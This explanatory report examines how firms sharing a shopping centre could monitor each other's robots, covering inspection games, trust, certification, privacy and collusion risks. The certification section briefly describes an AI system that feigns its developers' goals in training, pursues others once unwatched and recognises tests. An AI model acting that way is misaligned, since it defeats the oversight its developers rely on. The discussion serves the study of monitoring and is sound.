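By this arithmetic, the cheapest policy is to check almost nothing and set an enormous fine, but honest firms would sometimes have to pay the fine too. Suppose 1 per cent of checks wrongly find an honest report false. Firm B's four robots post 576 reports a day. If 5 per cent of them are checked, B would pay a wrongful fine of 19 units about every three and a half days. If one in 10,000 is checked, B would pay one only about every five years, but the fine would be 9,999 units, more than a fortnight's scanning.

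The average cost to B is almost the same in both cases, about 0.01 per report, but a small firm might not survive the larger fine. D might also leave the centre instead of paying, so raising the fine above the sum of D's deposit and the value to D of staying adds no deterrence.

Deterrence also makes cheating rarer, so the better a fine works, the larger the share of fined firms that are honest. A second, independent check with the same error rate before any fine would cut B's wrongful fines from two a week to about one a year.

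### Why the checks must be random

The deterrence condition has to hold for every report. If D knows the firms check the east corridor on Mondays, it can scan there on Mondays and do no other scanning that week.

Even a random schedule can leave safe days if D can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period and faces somebody who sees each one happen. Suppose the landlord can afford one surprise inspection of D's robots a week, D wants to cheat on one day, and the fine is seven times the gain. By the paper's formula, the landlord should inspect with probability 1/14 on each of the first six days and 8/14 on the seventh. If D waits for the inspection before cheating, it will have a safe day left in three weeks out of seven, on average.

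If the landlord instead decided at random each morning whether to visit, with a one in seven chance, it would still visit once a week on average. But D would risk a visit every day, and the same fine would deter it every day because the fine has to exceed only 6. The landlord could also use checks that D can't see, such as reviewing camera footage.

### Why some cheating persists

The condition also assumes that the firms keep checking even when no one cheats. If D never cheats, firm A can save money by not checking, but once A stops, D gains by cheating. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), one side always gains by changing its choice, so in the only equilibrium both choose at random.

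Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard calculation. Suppose a check costs k and catching a cheat is worth v to the inspector. If a share x of reports is false, a check earns xv − k on average. The inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when this is zero, and D is indifferent between scanning and cheating when the deterrence condition is exactly balanced. In equilibrium, therefore,

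share of false reports = k/v and share of reports checked = 1/(1 + F)

With k at 0.2, v at 4 and F at 19, D fakes 5 per cent of its reports and the inspector checks 5 per cent. If the firms raise the fine to 39, the inspector checks only 2.5 per cent, which saves money, but D still fakes 5 per cent. To reduce cheating, the firms would have to make checks cheaper or reward the inspector more for catching a cheat.

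They could also take away the inspector's freedom to stop inspecting. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule that others can verify, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). It suits an inspector with nothing to hide, but a cheat can hardly announce when it plans to cheat.

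Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the size of the fine does matter in finite populations, where chance plays a part. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful members of their own group until each group had settled on a single behaviour. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over when the penalty was in between. The result for large penalties depends on a modelling choice, because a larger penalty also makes the simulated inspectors change their behaviour more slowly.

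Their result for very small numbers of inspectors is more worrying. If crime starts out rarer than k/v, inspectors find too little to cover their costs, so they all stop inspecting and crime takes over. The same could happen in a shopping centre with little cheating if it paid its monitors only for the cheating they found.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

A firm can also spend less on monitoring by checking a partner less often once that partner has earned its trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring, so an outside observer can measure it. In their model, two players play a game over many rounds. In each round, both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and the other gets S. A player that checks what its partner did in a round loses ε from its payoff.

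The model has five strategies. Two never check, because one always cooperates and the other always defects. *Tit-for-tat* checks every round and copies its partner's last move. The trusting strategy starts as tit-for-tat, but once its partner has cooperated θ more times than defected, it cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks only with probability p. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The betraying strategy cooperates until it has earned this trust, then always defects.

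Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds, the threshold is 5, p is 0.1 and a check costs 0.2. Checking every round costs 10. The trusting strategy makes five checks at the start and an average of 4.5 over the remaining 45 rounds, for an average total cost of 1.9.

A partner that turns on it after the threshold gains until the next check. The average number of rounds this takes is

m = (1 − (1 − p)<sup>r − θ</sup>)/p

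where r is the number of rounds. Here m is 9.9, so the betrayer gets about 10 rounds of gain. The model's total payoffs are then

betrayer: θ(1 − ε) + Tm

truster: θ(1 − ε) + Sm − ε(r − θ − m)

The table uses T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

| Pair | Total for each player over 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Two players that always check | 40.0 |
| Two trusting players | 48.1 |
| A truster and a betrayer | −8.0 for the truster, 18.9 for the betrayer |

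The truster loses about 5 while its partner exploits it, then pays about 7 to check a partner that will never cooperate again. It would do better to stop dealing with that partner. The partner also does much worse than if it had stayed honest. But a partner that waits to cheat until nine or fewer rounds remain gains more than it loses, so firms should return to full checking before a contract ends.

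Perret and colleagues let these strategies compete in a population of 100 players that tended to copy higher earners. They mapped the results for T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, with the threshold set at 3, p at 0.25 and the cost of a check at 0.25. Trust raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high, especially in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below 0. When checks had an intermediate cost, the trusting strategy was the most common of the five. When checks had a high cost, players that always defected were the most common, but adding the two trust-based strategies still raised cooperation.

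In the *snowdrift game*, where a player still gains something by cooperating with a defector, trust was common but made little difference. Trust did not raise cooperation in the *stag hunt*, where T is below 1, so a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. Checking helped cooperation get started there, but then players that always cooperated without checking took over. At the shopping centre, the daily scan resembles the prisoner's dilemma and guarding the five entrances resembles the stag hunt, so trust would help the firms more with scanning than with guarding.

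Errors made trust more useful. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations, but a truster overlooks any mistake in a round it doesn't check. Trust still raised cooperation at error rates of up to 10 per cent, with the largest effect in the prisoner's dilemma at 2 to 3 per cent. With errors, trust also helped in the stag hunt. Checking less often, by lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04, raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma.

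In the model, the threshold and p are fixed rather than evolving, and a player cannot regain lost trust. Each game has only two players, while the hazard map has five firms. The threshold is also lenient, because it requires only that good rounds outnumber bad ones by a set margin. A robot that completes 60 per cent of its scans would reach a margin of 5 after about 25 checks, so the firms should use the sequential test to decide when to relax monitoring.

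### Leaving the checks to somebody else

Suppose auditing D costs 1 unit a day and stops it from skipping its hour of scanning. The other four firms each gain 0.6 a day, or 2.4 in total, so the audit is worth buying for the group. But no firm will buy it alone, because it would pay 1 to gain 0.6. Briata and Fragnelli (2017), in *Free-Riding in Common Facility Sharing*, describe a similar problem when several parties divide a facility's upkeep among its users. A non-user can pay for a check on who the users are, but each non-user hopes another will pay.

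A *second-order free-rider* does its shared duty but leaves others to do the monitoring and punishing. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, modelled the damage this can do. In their model, players decide whom to help using a shared record of standing, which costs money to run. Players who use the record without paying for it receive as much help as those who pay, but save the fee, so they gradually displace the payers until nobody funds the record and cooperation collapses.

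Their remedy is to collect the fee before each round and mark anyone who hasn't paid as "nasty". Players refuse to help a nasty player, however well it has treated others. In their example, helping costs 1 and is worth 1.5 to the recipient, players accidentally fail to help 1 per cent of the time, and the fee is 0.3. Once nearly everyone pays, a paying player gains about 0.49 a round from exchanging help, which covers the fee, while one that evades it gets no help. About 61.5 per cent of possible starting mixes led to everyone paying.

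Prepayment works because the five firms can see whether A has paid its bill, whereas they can't easily tell how carefully A's robots watch their neighbours. The main analysis assumes perfect payment records and leaves out players that pay the fee but still help those who don't. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that such players can spread by chance. In the shopping centre, somebody would have to make sure all the firms withheld lift priority from a firm in arrears.

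Firms can free-ride even on setting up the agreement. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated players that paid to propose agreements, before knowing whether the other side would accept, and others that only accepted them. Anyone who broke an agreement compensated the other party. In one-off encounters, the two kinds coexisted. The model's formula gives three proposers for every acceptor if proposing costs 0.25 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Without acceptors, defectors took over, because proposers paid to make offers that were refused. In longer relationships, acceptors generally reduced cooperation, so five firms that share a building for years would probably do best to split the legal costs of setting up their agreement.

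### Paying whoever finds a violation

A reward gives firms a reason to check without being asked. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a reward system for software agents that post content online. An agent pays one token to post. Any agent with fewer than a set number of tokens volunteers to check the post, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The chosen agent earns tokens only if it finds a violation. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent can't avoid its share of checking by leaving and returning under a new name.

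If violations are accidental and occur with probability b, the reward for finding one is 1/b tokens, so a check earns one token on average. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, this is very close to an equilibrium, and the volunteers catch every violation.

Rewarding volunteers for finding violations cannot eliminate deliberate cheating. If volunteers caught every violation, nobody would cheat, and there would be no rewards to earn. Volunteers would then approve posts without checking them, and cheating would become profitable again. The designer can at best choose a small violation rate, β*, and pay 1/β* tokens for each violation found. If β* is 5 per cent, the reward is 20 tokens.

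The scheme needs no fines, but it needs many more checks. If an honest post is worth 1 to its sender, and a violation is worth κ when undetected and 0 when caught, the system must check each post with probability 1 − 1/κ. For example, if a true hazard report is worth 1 to D and an undetected false one is worth 1.25 because D skips the scan, the firms would have to check 20 per cent of reports. Under Alechina and colleagues' formula, they would raise this to 60 per cent if they found that 10 per cent of reports were false, and stop checking if they found only 4 per cent. The rule keeps cheating at 5 per cent by increasing checks when the rate is higher and reducing them when it is lower. The researchers call it perverse that the system aims for some violations.

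The landlord could instead put invented reports in the audit queue, without showing them on the live map, so that monitors would have violations to find even when every firm was honest. The landlord could also see which monitors approve everything. Alechina and colleagues did not propose this.

They also found that, leaving aside the few violations that remain, checking raises total welfare if each violation does more harm than κ − 1 + (1 − 1/κ)α, where α is the cost of a check. With κ at 1.25 and α at 0.2, the threshold is 0.29. If a scan's benefit is three times its cost, as before, a missing scan does 0.75 of harm, so the firms should check.

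A pair of colluding robots might take turns posting false reports and finding them. The system chooses the monitor at random and takes the reward from a randomly chosen agent, so the colluders are as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. However, the theorems require a large population, and the centre has only 20 robots. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction, but with 100 agents the largest deviation was ten times as large. The simulations tested whether tokens kept circulating, not whether agents would learn to cheat. The scheme also assumes that a monitor can quickly prove what it found, which is harder when a cleaner has already mopped up the spill.

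### The landlord as monitor

A landlord can add the cost of monitoring to the rent instead of waiting for volunteers, and a firm that refused to pay would be breaking its lease. Checking 5 per cent of the centre's 2,880 daily reports at 0.2 units each would cost 28.8 units a day, or 5.76 per firm. That would add 1 per cent to the 576 units each firm already spends on scanning every day.

Danassis and Faltings (2019), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, give the monitor a more limited job. In their simulations, agents compete for resources that only one can use at a time, and an authority logs each successful use, as a port authority does for ships. The authority sets quotas and punishes agents that exceed them, for example by refusing further access. It doesn't need to know anyone's plans, which would appeal to competing firms.

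The authority can also enforce quotas with artificial money. Suppose each robot starts with 100 units and a charging session costs 100. After a successful session, the landlord keeps 1 unit as commission and returns 99, so the robot can't afford another session until the next cycle, when the price falls to 99. A robot that wanted to save up its money and buy two sessions at once would have to wait 69 cycles. Danassis and Faltings would make the commission even smaller or replace the currency regularly. They still require punishments, because the money doesn't stop a robot from driving into a bay without paying.

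This kind of log records a robot's use of the building but not what it contributes. A lift controller can count D's rides, but the landlord would need cameras or test hazards to find out whether D scanned the floor.

The landlord's interests also matter. Forschung Sachsen-Anhalt's *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games* points out that the textbook inspection game leaves out whom the monitor acts for, who pays its reward and who receives the fine. If the landlord kept a fine of 19 after a check that cost 0.2, it would have a strong reason to accuse firms. If it received only a fixed fee, it would save money by skipping checks. The firms could pay a fixed fee, send the fines to a charity and test the landlord by submitting a few false reports.

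| Who checks | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm that chooses to | The firm that checks | Each firm waits for another |
| A shared service | All five firms, in advance | The firms must penalise those that don't pay |
| Any robot that volunteers | A randomly chosen token holder | Monitors need violations to find |
| The landlord | All five firms, through the rent | The landlord may favour a tenant or neglect the checks |

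A landlord with no robots of its own looks like the best choice for five firms, mainly because it can commit to a random schedule and collect the cost from everyone. The token scheme would suit a large, open population with no landlord.

### Certifying machines before entry

Loke would start earlier, by admitting only machines their makers designed to cooperate. He argues that a machine using shared space should try cooperating first and consider alternatives only if that causes problems. He takes this from Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to follow the same rule. A machine could also apply the test directly, by choosing the action it would have all the machines take.

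Loke's example is the stag hunt. Two hunters do best if they catch a stag together, a hunter who goes after a rabbit alone does less well, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Machines that cooperate first would catch the stag. If a rabbit were worth more than a share of the stag, these machines would still hunt the stag and do worse, while machines that asked what everyone should do would choose the rabbits. Loke therefore limits "cooperate first" to suitable situations.

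He suggests checking the design with a certification test similar to a driving test, run partly in simulation. A delivery robot might have to make way for a cleaning robot, move in single file through a narrow passage, warn others of hazards and help a robot that has broken down. A city could also provide cooperation rules for robots to download.

Certification has a clear advantage over the other arrangements because each operator or maker can pay to test its own machines, so no firm has to buy checks that mostly benefit its rivals. It could also catch robots that obstruct others because nobody trained them to give way.

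Loke concedes that no test can cover every situation and that others may exploit a cooperative machine, through a fault or malice. He also accepts that cooperating can leave the individual machine worse off and may conflict with what its owner requires. That conflict is stronger in the shopping centre than in the stag hunt. A stag hunter has no reason to desert a partner who is sure to stay, but D gains by skipping its scan even when all the others do theirs. If D's robot were asked what everyone should do, it would answer "scan", but D would still have a reason to change its software.

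Tests can also miss rare behaviour. A robot that misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, and it would take about 300 tests to cut that to 5 per cent. More tests wouldn't help if the robot could recognise them. Perret and colleagues compare their betraying strategy to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals in training and pursues different goals once they stop watching closely. Certification with no later checks amounts to setting p to zero in their model. The betrayer in the earlier example would then gain for all 45 remaining rounds instead of about 10.

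The firms would therefore still have to monitor whether the robot runs the software that passed, whether its sensors still work and whether it does its scans. They could require a new test after each major update, since an update can sharply change how a model cooperates. Checking the software version is cheap if the robot has a tamper-resistant chip that reports it. But that check would not detect a dirty camera, or an owner who keeps the robot in the storeroom during its scanning hour.

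## What do firms and the public give up when machines are monitored?

Checking whether firm D left its robot in the storeroom during its scanning hour requires a record of where the robot was. That record also covers the robot's paid work and the people it passed, which have nothing to do with the scanning agreement.

### What a rival could read in a delivery log

Suppose firm B's four robots each deliver for ten hours a day and make 240 drops between them. For each drop, the log records the time, route, lift, shop door, and the robot's load before and after.

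| What the log contains | What firm A could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Stops at each shop door | Who B's customers are and how much each one orders |
| Times of the stops | Which customers want early delivery, and when B is short of robots |
| Routes and lift rides | Shortcuts and timetables that B worked out by trial and error |
| Load before and after each stop | Which customers order heavy goods |
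| Charging and idle time | How much more work B could take on |

Forty robot-hours for 240 drops is ten minutes a drop. A runs similar robots, so it knows what ten minutes of robot time costs. It can estimate the lowest price B could afford to offer B's largest customer, a pharmacy, and bid slightly less.

But B's robots work in public corridors, so A can learn some of this without the log. If A's robots see one drop in ten, they see about 720 a month. The pharmacy receives 36 of the 240 daily drops, or 15 per cent. If the sightings are a random sample, A's estimate of that share will usually be within 3 percentage points. Keeping the log secret therefore protects B's customer list only if the firms also delete what their robots see of each other, which is hard to check.

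Robots that negotiate in words can also give secrets away. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) analyses software agents that deal with other organisations' agents. It cites research in which agents disclosed private information despite instructions to withhold it, for example while justifying a decision. If B's robot says it won't pull over because the pharmacy's order is due at 9.15, it reveals a customer and a deadline. Such leaks add up over many messages, and a rival can learn something even from the pattern of refusals, so Reid and colleagues consider filtering individual messages only a partial solution.

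### Showing less of the log

Checking the scanning agreement requires far less than the full log. A daily summary such as "138 of 144 scans completed" reveals no customers. A total for the whole building reveals even less about each firm, unless the group is small. If only B and D deliver parcels, D can subtract its own deliveries from the building's total to get B's.

A summary is also easy to falsify, so somebody must be able to check the records behind it. B can allow this without handing over the log by using a *Merkle tree*. At the day's end, the robot hashes each of its 144 scan records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single code remains. B publishes that code. The auditor picks seven records at random, and B reveals only those, each with the eight other hashes needed to recompute the published code. If B had altered any of the seven after publishing the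 code, the codes wouldn't match. Each record should include a secret random number. Otherwise, a rival that obtained the hashes could guess likely records and check them against the hashes.

A *zero-knowledge proof* hides even the sampled records. B could prove that the log behind its published code contains at least 137 scans of the agreed stretch, with no gap longer than 20 minutes, without revealing when any scan took place. Reid and colleagues recommend claims of this kind, such as an agent certifying that it has enough money without disclosing its balance.

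Such a proof covers only what B logged, so a robot with a cap over its camera could still pass. The firms must also decide in advance what B has to prove, so an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong still needs to read the records.

The firms could instead release full logs after a delay of, say, three months. B's routes may have changed by then, but most of its customers probably won't have. In the earlier example, D gained by skipping scans if the others took 18 days or more to notice, so the delay would also ruin deterrence if nobody saw the logs sooner. A neutral party would have to see the records immediately, with the delay applying only to competitors.

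### Shoppers and staff in the recordings

When firm C's robot films firm B's robot at a crossing, it also films everybody standing there. This affects staff more than shoppers, who visit only occasionally and can go elsewhere if they object. Staff are there every day and would have to change jobs to avoid being filmed. A cleaner who opens the loading bay at six each morning would appear in several firms' recordings, and anyone who combined them could work out the cleaner's hours, breaks and companions.

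Most monitoring doesn't require pictures of people. To check whether B gave way, C's monitor needs B's position, B's speed and a record of whether anything occupied the region to B's right. C's robot can work these out on board and discard the pictures within seconds. This approach is consistent with European data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

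The possibility of disputes makes it harder to justify deleting video. Suppose each robot keeps only the last ten minutes of video and saves a clip when a monitor reports a violation. The 20 robots would then hold a little over three hours of video. If they worked ten hours a day and kept everything for 30 days, they would hold 6,000 hours. But with the ten-minute limit, if A complained on Tuesday that B had refused to pull over on Monday, the video showing a pallet in B's way would be gone. Longer storage protects firms from false accusations but reduces the privacy of everyone else who was recorded.

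One compromise is for the robot to save a clip whenever it refuses a request, blur any people in the clip, and delete it if nobody complains within a week. Even after blurring, colleagues may recognise someone who works at the same door every morning.

Tracking visitors' own robots raises a similar problem, even without cameras, because a log of where a shopper's robot went is effectively a log of the shopper's errands, including any trip to the pharmacy.

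### How connected cars separate names from reports

Connected cars have to be accountable without letting others track their drivers. They broadcast their position, speed and direction, typically up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can avoid collisions. A false message could make other cars brake, so each message carries a digital signature. But if a car always signed the same way, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it around town.

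The American design, the Security Credential Management System, gives each car short-lived certificates, typically 20 for each week. Each acts as a *pseudonym*, a temporary name that other cars can verify but can't connect to an owner. The car regularly switches between them.

Suppose a car receives a message from a vehicle that claims to be in the same spot as a lorry. The car can send the message, with its own observations, to a *misbehaviour authority*, which collects such reports and decides whether to exclude the sender. If the authority receives ten reports about ten pseudonyms, it needs to know whether they concern ten cars or one, but it can't find out by itself.

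The design divides the necessary information among several bodies. A registration authority knows which car applied for certificates but can't read them. Another body issues the certificates without knowing which car will receive them. Two *linkage authorities* each hold a different secret number, or seed, for every car. In simplified form, the seeds for week t are a<sub>t</sub> and b<sub>t</sub>, and each authority computes the next week's seed with a hash function H:

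a<sub>t+1</sub> = H(a<sub>t</sub>) and b<sub>t+1</sub> = H(b<sub>t</sub>)

Certificate number j for that week carries the value

v<sub>t,j</sub> = F(a<sub>t</sub>, j) ⊕ F(b<sub>t</sub>, j)

Here F scrambles the number j using the seed as a key, and ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit. Neither linkage authority can calculate the value alone.

To learn whether two suspect certificates belong to the same car, the misbehaviour authority needs help from the issuer and a linkage authority. To exclude the car, it also needs the registration authority and the other linkage authority. It then publishes the car's two current seeds. Every other car can use them to calculate the excluded car's values for this week and all later weeks, and so ignore its messages. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the seeds don't reveal the car's earlier journeys.

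This protection fails if one company runs all the bodies or if they share their data informally. Changing pseudonyms also does little for a car alone on a road, because an observer sees one pseudonym replaced by another at the same place and speed. The scheme protects drivers from being tracked through their messages, but it doesn't protect pedestrians filmed by a car's camera.

Standards cover parts of this system. IEEE 1609.2.1 describes how vehicles obtain certificates, and in 2023 the European standards body ETSI published TS 103 759 on reporting misbehaviour. Even with a standard report format, the authority must still decide which reports to believe. Deployment has been slower. Volkswagen began selling cars with the radios in Europe in 2019, but in 2023 the American road safety regulator withdrew its proposal to require them in new cars. It is unclear how far any operator was running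 a full misbehaviour authority by 2026, so the cars are more useful as an example of the design than as evidence of how well it works.

Pseudonyms would hardly disguise the 20 resident robots, which anyone can recognise by their shape or logo. Pseudonyms would work better for visitors' robots, especially if many were the same model. For both groups, the centre could copy the division of knowledge by having an independent body receive reports under code numbers while the landlord keeps the list of owners. The two would combine their records only when several reports justified an investigation.

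### Why a cartel needs monitoring

Monitoring can also harm the public by making it easier for the firms to fix prices. Suppose the five firms secretly agree to charge every shop more for deliveries. Each firm could then gain by offering secret discounts to take customers from the others. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argues that such an agreement holds only if its members can detect these price cuts. If they detect cuts slowly or miss many, they have to keep prices close to the competitive level so that cheating brings little gain.

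Stigler calculated the chance that a rival detects price cuts with the formula used earlier for audits of false scan reports. If the rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing of any given cut, it has a 63 per cent chance of hearing of at least one if there are 100 cuts, and is almost certain to hear of at least one if there are 1,000.

Cartel members have to distinguish cheating from bad luck, much as the firms do with missed scans. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 is weak evidence that the die is unfair, but losing 400 in 1,000 would leave practically no doubt.

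Stigler assumed that a cartel member suspects cheating when it loses unusually many regular customers and one rival gains unusually many of them. He calculated how much business a price-cutter could take from each rival without arousing suspicion. The figures below are for five sellers whose customers return to the same supplier nine times in ten.

| Number of buyers in the market | Undetected gain from each rival, as a share of the price-cutter's average sales |
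|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 5.6% |
| 400 | 2.6% |

If A had B's delivery log, it wouldn't need these statistics, because it would see B's robot stopping at a shop that used to be A's customer.

The log would also make a stronger form of collusion practical, in which firms fix each other's market shares and inspect each other's output. Stigler thought this was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts, but noted that inspection is costly or ineffective for services. Robots that log every delivery make a delivery firm's output almost as easy to measure as a steelmaker's.

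The firms' safety agreement has the structure a cartel needs. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defined collusion as using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a higher-than-competitive outcome and punish it for departing from one. The scanning agreement also rewards compliance and punishes cheating, but to prevent accidents. If A saw B's robots serving a new shop, A could retaliate by filing complaints about B's scans until B lost its lift priority, and to an outsider this would look like enforcement of the safety rules.

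Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, describe two arrangements that the centre should avoid. In the first, "Messenger", people agree on a cartel and use computers to monitor it and punish cheating. American prosecutors brought a case of this general kind in 2015 against poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace, who had allegedly written software to coordinate their prices. In the second, "Hub and Spoke", many competitors use the same pricing algorithm, and its developer may help to orchestrate the collusion. A company that sold all five firms both monitoring and pricing software would be well placed to help them collude.

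The law deals more easily with the Messenger than with software that learns to collude by itself. According to Harrington, American courts look for an agreement between firms and almost always want evidence that they communicated. He concluded that collusion by pricing programs without human intervention did not violate the main American law against cartels. The five firms would meet regularly and share data channels for safety. This would give them opportunities to make an illegal agreement and could make it harder to tell one from legitimate cooperation.

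### The Danish concrete prices

Denmark's antitrust authority unintentionally tested the effect of publishing reliable information about competitors. Ready-mixed concrete firms had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, often of a quarter or more. In October 1993, the authority decided to collect invoice prices and publish them by firm, hoping buyers would shop around and push prices down.

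The authority published prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions, usually about three months after the sales. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

The change was clearest around Aarhus. The authority released the January 1994 prices in April and the April prices in early July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants studied there rose by 20 to 25 per cent. The plants' prices had earlier varied by up to 30 per cent around their average, but eventually varied by only 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

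Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the increase. Production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, the industry had produced over 50 per cent more than in 1994 while using only about 41 per cent of its plants' capacity. Wages hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. The researchers concluded that publication had probably reduced competition by exposing previously secret discounts.

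The regional pattern supports them. Prices rose more around Aarhus, where the published prices covered nearly the whole local market, than in Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half the sites. They also rose less in northern Jutland, where the sampled plants were far apart and might already have been local monopolies. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers had only seven quarterly observations, no data from before publication or from regions without it, and no figures for individual firms' costs. They do cite two studies of American railways that found higher freight rates after Congress required disclosure of contract terms.

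The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996, acknowledging that actual prices had moved towards list prices only by rising.

Delaying release by three months did not prevent the price increase, so delay would be a weak safeguard for the shopping centre if each firm's figures remained identifiable. Albaek and colleagues doubted that the industry's trade association could have provided the same service, because firms that give secret discounts have reason to misreport their prices. The authority solved that problem by collecting invoices, and tamper-evident robot logs could solve it for a delivery cartel.

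Scan records contain no prices, however, and say little about who bought what. The danger comes mainly from collecting delivery data with them.

### What competition authorities advise

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat exchanges about current or future prices as especially harmful. Their assessment of other exchanges depends on how sensitive, old, detailed and public the data is. They suggest that firms pooling data see only their own figures and the combined result, and that an independent party manage the pool.

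American authorities used to offer a clearer rule. A 1996 policy for health care, which firms in other industries also followed, treated some information exchanges as generally safe. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter. The five firms in the shopping centre might just have qualified, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the policy in 2023.

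Authorities have also restricted publication, or considered doing so. Concrete Products (2013) reported that Britain's Competition Commission was considering limits on the release of cement-market data, including government data. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that in 2016 the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding future prices. Such announcements let competitors signal their plans to each other without committing themselves to customers.

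Hazard warnings and scan counts are unlikely to worry these authorities. The firms should keep planned prices, spare capacity and deliveries to named customers out of the shared system, because sharing that information is much more likely to worry them.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

For the shopping centre, Idowu and colleagues mainly suggest making rivals' conduct harder to observe. Agents can submit sealed, one-off bids. A platform can delay feedback, combine it into totals, restrict messages to what a task needs and change the agents' pseudonyms. Each measure makes it harder for a cartel to discover who broke its agreement.

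Sealed bids can have the opposite effect if the results become public. Stigler called sealed bidding "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting" when officials open the bids publicly and disclose every bidder's price. If the landlord uses sealed bids to choose a delivery contractor, it should therefore keep the bidders' prices confidential. But the firms and shops would then find it harder to tell whether the landlord had taken a bribe, so the landlord could let an outside auditor inspect the bids.

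Changing pseudonyms could also let a cheat escape a bad reputation, as Reid and colleagues point out. The connected-car design addresses this by letting the authorities link the changing names when necessary, while other participants see only the names. In the shopping centre, pseudonyms would work better in online bidding than in a corridor where everyone can see who owns each robot.

Reid and colleagues also recommend watching the whole market for synchronised price changes and matching sequences of bids, and automatically pausing trade when they appear. They argue that a shared agreement must make anti-collusion controls compulsory, since firms profit when their agents collude. They cite a study of German petrol stations that found margins about 36 per cent higher after firms facing one or two competitors adopted pricing algorithms. But a system that detects suspicious prices needs every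 firm's prices, and a cartel could use the same data to catch members who break its agreement.

Researchers have tested only some of these ideas. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which learning programs set prices on competing platforms. Penalizing prices above the market average reduced collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. They also cite a study of language-model agents in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion, which is a reason for the five firms not to buy identical pricing software.

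Both 2026 papers are mainly conceptual. Idowu and colleagues say they did not validate all their proposals experimentally, and Reid and colleagues offer an analytical framework rather than a trial. The shipping remedy was a real intervention, but Idowu and colleagues don't report its effect on prices. The tests they describe were of pricing software, not robots, so it is unclear whether restricting robots' data would prevent collusion without letting more free-riders go undetected.

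### Who should hold the records

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rival firms | They have good reason to look for violations and can do so immediately | They learn each other's customers and could police a cartel |
| The landlord | It knows the tenants and can enforce penalties | It could use delivery volumes to raise rents or to favour a firm, and watch its own staff |
| An independent body | It doesn't compete for deliveries or set rents | A single leak exposes all five firms |

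Rivals are the worst choice to store one another's monitoring data long term, although their robots need to exchange positions and hazard warnings in real time to avoid accidents. The firms can agree to delete the positions within minutes, but they need somebody else to keep the evidence of cheating.

The landlord is better suited to running checks than to storing everything they produce. If B's log shows that its deliveries have doubled, the landlord can demand a higher rent when the lease is up for renewal. Idowu and colleagues argue for separating oversight from operation, so that a team responsible for an agent's performance doesn't also set the thresholds for detecting its misconduct. A landlord that runs its own cleaning robots has a similar conflict of interest.

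An independent body seems the best of the three, provided it doesn't hold the full logs either. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the records of what its own agents did, which commits it to that account. In the shopping centre, each firm could store its own signed log and publish only the daily code. The independent body would receive scan counts and reports of misbehaviour, and open individual records for random audits or disputes. The landlord would apply any penalty.

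Suppose A claims that D skipped its noon scan. The independent body asks D for the noon record, compares it with the lift's log and, if necessary, asks C for a clip with the people blurred. D can see the evidence and reply to it. A learns only whether its complaint was justified, so it doesn't find out that D's robot was delivering to one of A's former customers at the time.

A building with 20 robots may be too small to support its own monitoring body, and a company that served many buildings would be cheaper. But that company would hold data on the same delivery firms across the city. If it sold them advice on prices or let them see one another's records, it could become the hub of a much larger cartel. Its contract should forbid both, and the firms should pay an outside auditor to check who has opened the records.
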